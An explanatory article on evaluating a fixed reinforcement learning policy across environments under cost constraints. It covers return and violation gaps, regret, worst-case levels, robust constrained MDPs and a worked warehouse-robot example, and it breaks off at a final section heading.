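# Measuring how consistently a learned policy performs across deployment environments under constraints

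## Policies, constraints and the environments they meet

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts so that later actions earn more. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action based on what the program observes. Engineers usually train a policy in one place, such as a simulator, a test hall or a single customer's site, and then run it in many others. A policy that earned high reward and stayed within its safety limits during training can earn too little reward or exceed those limits elsewhere, and the two failures may occur in different places.

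To measure how consistently a policy performs, an evaluator freezes it, runs it in several environments and compares the results. Researchers have not settled on one measure. Some use the worst result over a declared list of environments, some use the bad tail of a probability distribution, and some use an average that they then check on new environments. The most literal measures are the largest difference in performance and the largest difference in constraint violation between any two environments.

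### Reward, cost and budget

The basic model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, rewards, and a distribution over starting states. At each step, the policy picks an action a in the current state s, and the process moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), yielding a reward r(s, a, s′). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

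Rewards arrive at every step, and a policy needs one score. The usual score is the expected discounted sum

J_r(π, e) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where π is the policy, e is the environment, and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks rewards that come later. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. Papers differ over the word "return". Many use it for the total in a single run, which is a random number. Here the return is the expectation J_r(π, e), and a single run is an episode, which supplies one noisy observation of it.

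*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a constrained MDP as an ordinary MDP with an added cost function, a separate discount factor for cost, and a threshold. The cost function measures what the designer wants to limit, such as collisions or overheating. The expected total cost, J_c(π, e), has the same form as the return, and the threshold is the budget, d. The designer has to maximise J_r subject to J_c ≤ d, while an evaluator who receives a finished policy only has to determine J_r and J_c in each environment. The violation, max(J_c(π, e) − d, 0), is the amount by which cost exceeds the budget, so it is zero for any policy under budget, however far under it is.

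Discounting safety costs is slightly odd, since it makes a late collision count for less than an early one. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the common alternative of summing costs over a fixed number of steps without discounting.

A frozen policy can still change its behaviour. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a policy which takes in the whole history of an episode can adapt during that episode. For example, a robot might brake earlier after its first skid. The policy is still fixed because the same rule runs everywhere.

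### What a constraint can limit

Wachi and colleagues review seven kinds of constraint, which differ mainly in what the limit applies to:

- **Expected cost.** The total, averaged over many episodes, stays within the budget.
- **The probability of a bad event.** The chance that the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in an episode stays below some figure, say 1%. Control theorists know this as a joint chance constraint.
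- **Every step.** The cost at each step stays below a threshold, either on average at that step or with certainty.

A stricter form of the budget requires the total to stay within d in every episode with probability one. Wachi and colleagues observe that such constraints usually improve safety but reduce reward somewhat.

These constraints are related, but a policy that meets one may break another. The probability of at least one unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps (Boole's inequality), so a cap on the expected number also caps the probability, but a cap on the probability does not guarantee the same cap on the expected number. For example, if a robot enters a forbidden zone in 2% of its episodes and stays there for ten steps each time, its probability of an unsafe step is 0.02 per episode, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.2.

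A constraint on expected cost is weak because it limits only the average across episodes. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the resulting guarantee as merely statistical, because individual violations remain possible as long as the mean stays low. For example, a policy whose episodes cost 0 half the time and 50 the other half exactly meets a budget of 25. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) raises a further problem. The expectation is taken from the start of the episode, so a robot that has already reached a narrow passage full of people may face a high expected cost from there on, even though its policy meets the budget. The paper proposes bounding the expected future cost after every history the agent can reach. An "anytime" constraint instead forbids the cost accumulated so far from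 ever exceeding the budget.

Most of the literature on safe reinforcement learning uses expected cost, as do most measures that compare environments, although there is a strong case for the stricter forms when a robot works near people. From here on, "cost" means expected total cost unless stated otherwise.

### Five warehouses

In an invented example, a company has trained a delivery robot and runs the same policy in five warehouses, A to E. The return is based on completed deliveries over a shift. The cost is the number of moments when the robot comes too close to a worker, and the budget is 25 per shift. For now, the figures are expected values with no measurement error.

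| Warehouse | Return | Cost | Violation (budget 25) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 | 12 | 0 |
| B | 88 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 85 | 24 | 0 |
| D | 84 | 31 | 6 |
| E | 60 | 22 | 0 |
| Average | 81.4 | 21.8 | |

The average cost, 21.8, is well within the budget, but Warehouse D exceeds the budget by 6. This is the averaging problem from the previous paragraphs, now across warehouses. Low-cost shifts in A offset high-cost shifts in D in the average, which does not help the people who work in D.

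The problem in warehouse D can't be seen from return either, because D's return of 84 is close to C's. Warehouse E stands out on return because the robot does poor work there, but it stays within its budget.

### How environments come to differ

An environment, in the sense used here, is one complete setting in which the policy runs, with its own dynamics, starting states, rewards and costs. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, break a single step of interaction into parts and ask which part has changed. They end up with five:

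- the starting states (the charging dock in B is at the far end of the building);
- the observations (C is dim, and the camera image is noisier);
- the implementation of the policy (the robots in E run a compressed version of the network on a cheaper chip, so the same parameters produce slightly different actions);
- the transition dynamics (the floor in D is slick, and braking takes longer);
- the rewards (one site pays extra for speed).

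Their scheme has no separate entry for cost, but a cost signal can change in the same way as a reward. If D logs a near miss at one metre and the other sites log it at half a metre, part of D's 31 comes from the logging rule rather than the robot's behaviour. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) similarly warns that when several experts each define an environment and one of them uses larger rewards, that environment can dominate the result, so the experts need a common scale. Without one, a difference between two environments has no clear meaning.

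Delays are also classified as changes in observation or dynamics, rather than listed separately. A camera feed that arrives late changes the observation, because the policy sees an old state, while a motor command that takes effect late changes the dynamics. In both cases, the modeller has to add recent states or pending commands to the state description for the Markov assumption to hold.

Two environments can differate even when their sensor logs look the same. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, 70% of episodes in one setting begin with the agent on the left, and the camera is accurate. In the other setting, only 30% begin there, but the camera flips the image. In both settings, the first frame shows the agent on the left 70% of the time. The difference appears only when the agent moves, because the flipped image moves the wrong way. So an evaluator who judges two sites to be alike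 because their opening camera frames match may be wrong.

The timing of a change also matters. Kirk and colleagues use a contextual MDP, in which a "context" (a level number, a patient, a combination of city and weather) determines the environment and stays constant for the whole episode. The modeller has to decide how to treat change within an episode. Forklifts that move around D in a fixed pattern are part of D's dynamics, but if management replaces the pattern, D becomes a different environment.

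### A set of environments or a distribution over them

An evaluator can treat the five warehouses in two ways, and much of the later disagreement starts here.

An environment set is a list of environments that the policy must handle, with no probabilities attached. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014) introduced a formal version with a medical example in which a patient belongs to one of two populations, nobody knows which, and the therapy must work for either. The environments in that paper differ only in transition probabilities. Later versions let observations, rewards and starting conditions vary as well. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) explicitly excludes a distribution from the definition and scores a policy by the environment where it performs worst. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent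 sees only part of the state.) A set can also be infinite, such as every floor with a friction coefficient between 0.4 and 0.8.

The reason to leave probabilities out is that people often have no good ones. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) points out that several models may be plausible with no defensible way to weight them, and that an average under arbitrary weights can hide bad behaviour in one of them. In the warehouse example, the average cost of 21.8 weights the five sites equally. If half of all shifts took place in D and the rest were spread evenly over the other four, the average would be 25.25, and the same robot would be over budget.

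An environment distribution assigns probabilities to environments. Kirk and colleagues write it as p(c), a distribution over contexts, and define a policy's score as its expected return over contexts drawn from p(c). Their standard example is Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels. Researchers train on 200 levels and test on the full distribution those levels came from. Training and test environments can also come from different distributions, as when a policy learns in simulation and then runs on a physical robot. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) uses separate distributions for training and evaluation contexts.

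Whether to treat the environments as a fixed set or as a sample from a distribution depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. If the company owns five warehouses and will never own more, they form a set, and the policy fails in D because it goes over budget there. If the five are a random sample from several hundred customer sites, the failure in D suggests that the policy will probably exceed the budget at some of the others too, though one in five is a very rough estimate of the share. Using a distribution lets the evaluator draw conclusions about a sixth warehouse, but it assumes that the tested sites came from the same distribution as the sites where the robot will work. That assumption is doubtful if the company picked the five warehouses nearest to its head office, and the test results alone will not reveal the problem.

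### Three kinds of variation

If the company retrains its robot with the same algorithm on the same data and the cost in D moves from 31 to 27, the change is variation between training runs. If the software stays the same and the robot's cost in D is 29 on Tuesday and 34 on Wednesday, the difference is variation between episodes in one environment. The difference between 31 in D and 12 in A, each an expectation over many shifts with one policy, is variation between environments. Only variation between environments is the subject here, but the other two also affect the data, and people often mistake them for it.

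In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that one algorithm in one fixed MDP can produce policies that act quite differently across training runs, even when their returns are close. They call two such policies consistent if they choose similar actions in the states they visit. This definition does not cover safety, so an algorithm could score perfectly while producing the same unsafe policy in every run.

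Variation between episodes depends on both the policy and its environment. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, imagine a robot that cooks an excellent breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest. A robot that makes the same decent breakfast every day can have the same expected return. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested trained models on a physical robot arm in blocks of ten attempts. When the same model repeated the same ten object placements, its score changed by two successes on average. These models learned from human demonstrations rather than reward, but the same point applies. With only ten attempts per warehouse, a policy would often get different scores in two identical warehouses.

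Standard reliability tools mostly address these two kinds. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measure variation over time within a training run, across training runs, and across repeated runs of a fixed policy, but not between environments. They sensibly advise readers to inspect each environment separately. When they combine environments, however, they average an algorithm's rank in each, which does not show how far results fell in the worst one.

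The word "seed" causes much of the confusion. For Hussing and colleagues, different seeds mean different training runs. In Procgen, a seed selects the level, so different seeds mean different environments. A seed can also drive the random events inside a simulator, which Kirk and colleagues treat as variation between episodes and not as a context. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) uses "seed" for a test configuration, so "between-seed variance" there refers to differences between configurations, not training runs. Its formula for the variance of a measured score has one term for these differences and another for trial noise, and running more trials per task shrinks only the noise term.

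Even a careful breakdown of score variation can mix differences between environments with differences between policies. In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) split the variation in their scores into shares for the task, the training settings, the training seed and the evaluation episode. On continuous-control tasks, differences between tasks made up about 75% of the total for one family of methods and 24–45% for another. Because they trained a separate agent for each task, the task share reflects both the environment and the policy. To isolate the environment's contribution, an evaluator has to run one frozen policy in every environment, often enough in each for the episode noise to average out.

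## How the gaps are defined, and whether to report a difference or a level

Take one frozen policy π and a set E of environments. The return gap is the largest difference in return between any two members of the set:

G_r(π) = sup |J_r(π, e) − J_r(π, e′)|, over all pairs e, e′ in E.

"Sup" is short for supremum, the smallest number that no difference exceeds. It equals the maximum when one exists, but an infinite set may not have a maximum. The violation gap, G_v(π), has the same form, with the violation in place of the return.

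Each gap equals the maximum minus the minimum across environments, so it can be computed without comparing every pair. In any pair, the larger return is at most the highest in the set and the smaller is at least the lowest, so no difference exceeds the highest minus the lowest. The best and worst environments differ by exactly that amount. An infinite set may have no best or worst environment, but some pairs still come arbitrarily close to it. With five warehouses, the return gap requires only the five returns, not all ten pairwise differences. The highest return is 90 in A and the lowest is 60 in E, so the return gap is 30. The raw costs run from 12 in A to 31 in D, a range of 19. The violation is 6 in D and zero elsewhere, so the violation gap is 6.

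The return is lowest in E and the cost is highest in D, so none of these five sites is worst on both measures. An evaluator who checks safety only where the return is lowest will miss the high cost in D.

If the policy meets the budget in at least one environment, the smallest violation is zero, so the violation gap equals the largest violation. In most practical cases, the gap is therefore a level, even though it is defined as a difference. The two differ only when the policy exceeds the budget in every environment, which is when the evaluator most needs to know the level.

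### Measuring from one reference environment

Evaluators often have one special environment, such as the simulator, and compare everything else with it. Let D be the largest difference in return from that reference. Then

D ≤ G_r ≤ 2D.

The left inequality holds because the pairs that include the reference are among the pairs that define the gap. The right inequality follows from the triangle inequality, since the returns in any two environments each differ from the reference return by at most D.

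How much the reference understates the gap depends on where its return lies between the extremes. The largest difference from A is 30, the full gap. The largest difference from C, whose return is 85, is 25. The largest difference from a simulator with a return of 75, halfway between the extremes, would be 15, half the gap. Two sites can therefore be 30 apart even if every site is "within 15 of the simulator."

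### Published forms

Robotics researchers usually compare two environments, the simulator and the real world. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) defines the performance gap as the absolute difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and in reality. This is the return gap for a set of two environments. The paper distinguishes it from the reality gap, which is the mismatch between simulated and real dynamics and sensor readings. A robust policy can have a small performance gap even when the reality gap is large.

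Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define the gap as the simulated result minus the real one, without taking the absolute value. The metric can be anything that the evaluator calibrates and applies identically in both places. With return, a positive gap means that the policy did worse in the real world than in simulation. If the metric is a cost such as near misses, a positive gap means that the real robot caused fewer of them than the simulated one. The absolute version rates a robot that does better than expected as just as inconsistent as one that does worse by the same amount. That makes sense for judging the simulator, but much less for deciding whether to deploy the robot. Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, square the difference in success rates, which also loses the sign. They also list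 a level, the probability that the real success rate exceeds a chosen threshold, given the simulated one.

Yang, Chai and Wen (2026) use the maximum-minus-minimum range for language-model agents in *Harness Annealing*. They study the harness, the software around a model that tracks its progress, organises its work and checks its answers. They run each trained model under four nested harnesses, from bare tools up to tools with progress tracking, a prescribed workflow and an answer checker. Their Δ is the highest of the four scores minus the lowest. The model corresponds to the fixed policy, though it learned from demonstrations, not from reward, and each harness corresponds to a different environment. The paper also uses a signed gap between two harnesses, which is positive when the extra support helps.

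In their tests, a model with 9 billion parameters answered questions about software repositories, and another model graded the answers out of 100. Before training, the first model's scores spanned 7.35 points, and the lowest was 59.93. At the best checkpoint (a version saved during training), its scores spanned 0.57 points, and the lowest was 76.43. The difference and the level both improved here, but they don't always improve together.

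Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, measure the nominal return minus the worst-case return. The nominal return comes from the unperturbed setting, which is the fixed reference. The worst-case return is the return under the most damaging adversary that can shift the policy's observations by a limited amount at every step. The difference can't be negative, because the adversary can leave the observations unchanged. It can be smaller than the full range of returns, because a perturbation that raised the return above nominal would widen the range without changing this measure.

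### Regret and invariant policies

All of these measures compare one policy's results in different environments. Regret instead compares the policy with the best that any policy could do in the same environment:

Reg(π, e) = J*_r(e) − J_r(π, e),

where J*_r(e) is the highest return attainable in e. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this to a class of models by taking the maximum regret over the class, and calls the policy with the smallest maximum regret minimax optimal.

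Papers use "sim-to-real gap" for two different quantities. Aljalbout and colleagues use it for the difference between performance in simulation and in reality. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen and Hu, 2021) and *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) use it for regret in the real world, or how far the policy falls short of the best possible policy there. Suppose a robot earns 80 in both simulation and reality, and the best possible policy would earn 100 in reality. Its gap is 0 by the first definition and 20 by the second. If it earns 95 in simulation and 70 in reality, and 70 is the best possible there, its gap is 25 by the first definition and 0 by the second. A reader has to check which quantity a theorem about the "sim-to-real gap" bounds.

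*Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) uses both a worst-case level and regret to study policies that must work in unseen environments. Its setting is the contextual bandit, a one-step version of reinforcement learning in which the agent observes some facts, picks an action and receives a reward. In the paper's example, the agent observes two numbers, X¹ and X², but not a third, U. A high U raises the reward for action 0 and lowers it for action 1. X¹ equals γU plus noise, and γ depends on the environment. If γ is 1 in training, a positive X¹ suggests a positive U, so the agent learns to pick action 0 when X¹ is positive. If γ is −1 in deployment, a positive X¹ suggests a negative U, and the learned rule picks the wrong action. The relation between X² and the reward is the same in every environment, although the average of X² differs.

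A policy that uses only X² is invariant because, for any given value of X², its expected reward is the same in every environment. Its return gap can still be large. Suppose the reward is X² + U for action 0 and −X² − U for action 1, and X² has standard normal noise. The best rule based on X² alone picks action 0 whenever X² is positive, and its expected reward is the average absolute value of X². That is about 0.8 in an environment where X² has mean 0, and about 3 where it has mean 3. The return gap is about 2.2 because more reward is available in the second environment, even though the policy makes the best use of X² in both.

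Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the best invariant policy, chosen using only the training environments, has the highest worst-case expected reward over all environments, including unseen ones. The proof assumes that some set of observations is invariant and that each hidden variable affects the reward directly. It also assumes that for every environment there is another with the same distribution of observations, but where the misleading observations, such as X¹, carry no information about the hidden variables. This last assumption ensures that using X¹ cannot improve the worst-case reward. The paper acknowledges that if the environments differ only mildly, a policy that uses X¹ may do better in all of them. Without the last assumption, the paper's guarantee is weaker: in every environment, the invariant policy does at least as well as always taking the same action.

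In a simulation, they trained an invariant policy and one that used both numbers on 10,000 rounds, drawn from either two or six environments. They then measured each policy's regret against the best policy for each unseen environment. The invariant policy's regret stayed bounded, while the other policy's had no upper limit and could become large far from the training conditions. They present this as support for the theorem, but the theorem is about the lowest reward, and a policy with the best possible lowest reward can still have large regret.

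### What the budget, the scale and the weights change

Because costs are truncated at the budget, A and C both have a violation of zero, even though A could take 13 more near misses per shift and C only one. Truncation also makes the violation gap depend heavily on d. For any budget between 12 and 31, the gap equals 31 − d, so lowering the budget from 25 to 20 raises it from 6 to 11 without any change in the robot's behaviour. At a budget of 12 or less, the gap is 19, the full range of the raw costs. It can't go higher, because truncation never moves two costs further apart. Evaluators should use the raw range to measure how much the robot's safety varies and the violation to measure how badly it breaks the limit.

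When the truncation happens also matters. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) tracks a learning algorithm with a "soft" violation, which adds up the signed distances from the limit over all training rounds and truncates only the total, so slack in one round cancels excess in another. For the warehouses, the distances −13, −5, −1, 6 and −3 add up to −16, so the soft violation would be zero. Letting slack cancel excess may be reasonable across training rounds, but across warehouses it hides Warehouse D's excess, just as averaging did.

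*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) uses a relative gap, dividing the difference between training and test returns by the training return. Relative gaps can reverse the ranking that absolute gaps give. On a simulated two-legged walker, Andam and colleagues report that the return of a policy trained with a method called Radial fell from 3,114 to 543 under attack, while the return of one trained with their method, RaC-Mono, fell from 4,434 to 1,603. Radial had the smaller absolute drop, 2,571 against 2,831, but the larger relative drop, 83% against 64%.

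A relative gap also changes when a designer adds a constant to the reward. If the warehouse robot gets 100 extra points for finishing a shift, its returns run from 160 to 190. The gap is still 30, but it drops from 33% to 16% of the highest return. A relative gap is meaningless when the highest return is near zero. Absolute gaps avoid these problems but still need a common reward scale across environments.

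Evaluators who want a single figure for reward and safety can add the return gap to w times the violation gap, for some weight w. The robot then scores 30 + 6w, where lower is better. A competing policy with a return gap of 10 and a violation gap of 12 scores 10 + 12w. The competitor ranks higher only if w is below 3⅓, so the ranking depends on the choice of weight. The robot's score also combines its poor return in E with its constraint violation in D, so it doesn't describe performance in any one warehouse.

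Combining the two within each warehouse avoids this. Let each warehouse's loss be its shortfall from the highest return plus w times its violation. E's loss is 30 for any w, and D's is 6 + 6w, so the worst warehouse is E if w is below 4 and D if w is above 4. This at least makes the trade-off explicit, because choosing w means deciding how many points of return one near miss over budget is worth.

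Theory gives some guidance on the weight. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) bounds a sum of this kind, the shortfall in return plus a weight times the violation. This implies a bound on the violation alone only if the weight exceeds the optimal Lagrange multiplier, which is roughly the rate at which the best attainable return rises as the limit loosens. With a smaller weight, a policy could break the limit and gain enough return to more than offset the weighted violation.

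When the environment is uncertain, there may be no adequate weight. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a two-state example in which the best value of the constrained problem differs from that of the weighted problem, even with the best weight. It is safer to report return and violation separately.

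### Difference or level

Suppose a second policy has a return of 50 and a cost of 35 in all five warehouses. Its return gap, cost range and violation gap are all zero, but it exceeds the budget by 10 in every warehouse. Gaps alone would rank it above the original robot's policy, which has a higher return in every warehouse and exceeds the budget in only one.

The standard complaint against gaps is that a policy can have a small one because it performs poorly in both training and test. Kirk and colleagues point out that a random policy is likely to have no gap, and Yang and colleagues, in the harness study, give the same warning about a small Δ. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) tested methods that generate their own training levels and found small gaps between average training and test returns, because the policies did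 poorly on both.

A related flaw is that a gap can grow when a policy improves. If the robot's return in A rises from 90 to 95 and nothing else changes, the return gap grows from 30 to 35, even though the robot does no worse in any warehouse. A worst-case level never gets worse when one result improves.

The harness scores contain an example of this. On the harder of two benchmarks, the final checkpoint of the 35-billion-parameter model had a range of 1.36 points, and the checkpoint from which that stage of training began had a range of 2.13. Choosing the checkpoint with the smaller range would have meant choosing the one that scored lower under all four harnesses. Some of the score differences between the checkpoints are only about 0.3 points, and the study used one training seed, so the order under any single harness could be noise.

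Andam and colleagues report a much larger case on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Under the strongest attacks tested, the Radial policy's return fell from 4,054 to 4,028, a gap of 26, while their RaC-SA policy's return fell from 4,983 to 4,802, a gap of 181. Despite its larger gap, the RaC-SA policy still earned about 750 more under attack than Radial did without any attack. Predictability seems to be the only reason to prefer Radial here.

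Defenders of gaps care about predictability. Kirk and colleagues describe an algorithm with a better test score than its rival but a much larger gap. A user moving to a new setting may prefer the rival, because its performance in deployment is less likely to differ from its performance in training. They recommend the gap as an auxiliary measure, for breaking ties or for users who value assurance above expected performance.

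This defence can be made exact for constraints. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) considers an agent that learns in a simplified model of the true process. If costs in the model and the true process differ by at most δ, any policy that meets a budget of d − δ in the model meets a budget of d in the true process. For example, suppose the budget is 25 and costs in a simulator and a real warehouse never differ by more than 5. Holding the simulated cost to 20 guarantees that the real cost stays within budget, but if the simulated cost is only held to 23, the real cost could exceed the budget by up to 3. However, a tighter budget can rule out policies with higher returns.

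This is a good argument for gaps, but it requires the raw cost difference, since the violation gap leaves out how far each site's cost is below the limit. It also requires a bound that doesn't come from the test results. If the company has measured all five warehouses, it knows that the highest cost is 31 and doesn't need a margin. If it has measured only A, where the cost is 12, it needs to know in advance that costs elsewhere differ by at most 13. Theory can supply such a bound, or experience with similar policies might suggest one, but a gap measured over five sites doesn't guarantee anything about a sixth.

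Gaps can also be useful during training, where the algorithm raises the return at the same time. Andam and colleagues required the worst-case return to stay within a set fraction of the nominal return. This constrains the level of the worst-case return, but the minimum allowed falls if the nominal return falls. On each of three simulated robots, one of their two methods with this constraint had the highest worst-case return of all the methods tested, including RaC-Mono, which aims only to keep the worst-case return from dropping between updates. Too tight a tolerance could reduce the return, though. On HalfCheetah, under one family of attacks, one of the two methods had a return of 4,680 with a tolerance of 20% and only 888 with 10%.

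The other reason to report differences is that regret, the difference between the best return achievable within the budget and the policy's return, can help show whether the environment or the policy is responsible for a low return. The policy's return in warehouse E is 60, and neither that level nor the return gap of 30 explains why. If E has long aisles and few orders, the best achievable return there might be only 62. The regret would then be 2, and the warehouse would account for most of the low return. If another policy within the budget could achieve 88, the regret would be 28, and the robot's policy would have failed to cope with something specific to E.

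In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) show how far the two criteria can diverge. They train policies to work with unfamiliar partners and treat each combination of partners as an environment. In one test, two players play a three-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 4 if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player can get at most 3 in total against a partner who always defects, so no policy's worst result can exceed 3.

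| Training objective | Lowest return | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest worst-case return | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 2.26 | 3.79 |

The policy trained for worst-case return reaches the maximum of 3 by defecting most of the time. Two constant defectors earn 3 each, while cooperation would earn them 12 each, which would account for the policy's regret of 9 when it meets a copy of itself. The policy trained for regret earns 0.74 less against the defector but avoids most of that regret. Villin and colleagues suggest using worst-case return when results below some threshold are unacceptable, as in surgery, and regret when the concern is falling far short of what was possible.

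One weakness of regret is that every policy has zero regret in an impossible environment. This is fair to the policy but doesn't help the people who depend on it. If 62 is the most a safe robot can earn in E, a robot that earns 62 has zero regret, but the company may still decide not to deploy one there.

Calculating regret also requires the best attainable return in every environment, which is usually unknown. In a cooking game, Villin and colleagues estimated it by training a separate policy for each scenario for 10 million steps. If such a policy falls short of the true optimum, the estimated regret is too low. Training a policy to minimize regret also didn't reliably reduce it. On a set of outside test scenarios, the policy trained this way had a maximum regret of 187, compared with 118 for the policy trained for worst-case return.

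In a constrained problem, the benchmark for regret should be the best policy that meets the budget, because otherwise regret penalises a robot for staying within the budget. But a robot that exceeds the budget can then have negative regret. In D, the robot might earn 84 where the best safe policy earns 80, and its regret of −4 would look like good performance. A report therefore has to show regret next to the constraint violation in the same environment.

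The evidence so far supports the critics' view that levels are needed to judge whether a policy is acceptable. The gap is also worth reporting, since it measures how far a result in one environment can mislead about another. Reporting both takes little extra work because the gaps can be calculated from the highest and lowest levels.

| | Warehouse robot | Uniform policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest return | 60 (E) | 50 |
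| Highest return | 90 (A) | 50 |
| Lowest cost | 12 (A) | 35 |
| Highest cost | 31 (D) | 35 |
| Return gap | 30 | 0 |
| Cost range | 19 | 0 |
| Violation gap (budget 25) | 6 | 0 |
| Largest violation | 6 | 10 |

A reader can calculate the other rows from the first four and the budget, but can't recover the first four from the gaps alone. An evaluator should therefore report the lowest and highest return, the lowest and highest cost, the budget, and the environment in which each extreme occurred. Naming the environments shows that the robot's two problems are in different buildings and may need different repairs. Where a credible benchmark exists, the evaluator should also report the regret in the environment with the lowest return. With only five environments, reporting the result for each one is simpler.

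## First view: take the worst case over a declared set of environments

Supporters of the worst-case view judge a policy by its lowest return and its highest cost over a declared set of environments. The policy passes if its highest cost is within the budget.

The best argument for this view is that if the highest cost across the set is within the budget, the average cost is too, whatever probabilities someone assigns to the environments, because an average can't exceed the highest value. Conversely, if the average is within the budget under every weighting, so is the highest cost, because one possible weighting puts all the probability on the worst environment. The company may double its shifts in Warehouse D next year, or sell robots only to customers with slick floors, and the safety claim will still hold as long as those floors were in the set. A failed test also identifies a specific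 environment, so engineers know where to start.

With five warehouses, the evaluator can find the cost in each and take the highest. Theory is needed when the set is too large to list, as with the set of all transition models close to a simulator's.

### Two adversaries

A robust MDP replaces the single transition model with an uncertainty set of models. The modeller usually starts from a nominal model, such as the simulator, and adds every model within some distance of it. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) does this separately for each state and action, allowing every distribution over next states within a chosen radius of the nominal one. One common distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

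A robust constrained MDP adds a cost and a budget. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, who also tested policies in altered simulations, state the problem as

maximise over π: inf J_r(π, e), subject to sup J_c(π, e′) ≤ d,

where e and e′ each range over the whole set ("inf", the infimum, is the counterpart of sup for lowest values). Theorists describe this as a game against two adversaries, imaginary opponents who know the policy. One picks the model that minimises the return, and the other picks the model that maximises the cost. They may pick different models, just as the robot's lowest return was in Warehouse E and its highest cost in D. Mankowitz and colleagues also define a version with only the second adversary, for cases where changes in the environment should affect safety much more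 than return.

### Evaluating a fixed policy

Suppose a toy robot is either moving or stopped. It receives a reward of 1 per step while moving and nothing while stopped, and the discount factor is 0.9. Moving near people also incurs a cost of 0.1 near misses per step, and the budget is 0.85 discounted near misses. The robot starts out moving. Its policy is fixed, so the transition model has only two parameters: the probability p that a moving robot keeps moving and the probability q that a stopped robot restarts. Their nominal values are 0.8 and 0.5, and the uncertainty set allows each to vary by up to 0.1 in either direction.

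The robust Bellman operator, T, takes a guess v(s) at the worst-case return from each state and produces a better one:

(Tv)(s) = min Σₐ π(a|s) Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ],

where the minimum is over the transition probabilities that the set allows in state s. For the toy robot, this becomes

(Tv)(moving) = 1 + 0.9 × min over p of [ p v(moving) + (1 − p) v(stopped) ],

(Tv)(stopped) = 0.9 × min over q of [ q v(moving) + (1 − q) v(stopped) ].

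If the initial guess is zero everywhere, the first application gives 1 for moving and 0 for stopped. Moving is worth more than being stopped, so the adversary picks the lowest p and q, 0.7 and 0.4. The second application gives 1.63 and 0.36, the third gives 2.12 and 0.78, and the values settle at 6.30 and 4.93. To compute the worst-case cost, the evaluator uses the cost signal and takes a maximum instead of a minimum, and the adversary picks the highest p and q.

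| Model | p | q | Return | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | 0.8 | 0.5 | 7.53 | 0.75 |
| Lowest return | 0.7 | 0.4 | 6.30 | 0.63 |
| Highest cost | 0.9 | 0.6 | 8.77 | 0.88 |

The toy robot stays within its cost budget in the nominal model but exceeds it in the model where cost is highest. An evaluator who checked the cost only in the model with the lowest return would find 0.63, the lowest cost in the set, because the robot spends more time stopped there and so has fewer near misses.

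The values converge because the operator is a contraction. If two guesses differ by at most δ in any state, updating both under any single model averages each over next states, which can't widen the difference, and then multiplies by γ, which shrinks it to at most γδ. Taking the minimum over models can't widen it again. So each application multiplies the distance to the right answer by at most γ. The toy robot's first guess was off by at most 6.30, so 62 applications are enough to bring the error below 0.01. The same argument works with a maximum, so the cost calculation converges too.

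Grand-Clément observes that, for a fixed policy, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP. Its "action" in each state is a choice of transition probabilities, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. Standard methods for solving MDPs can then find the worst case.

### Why the adversary must choose independently in each state

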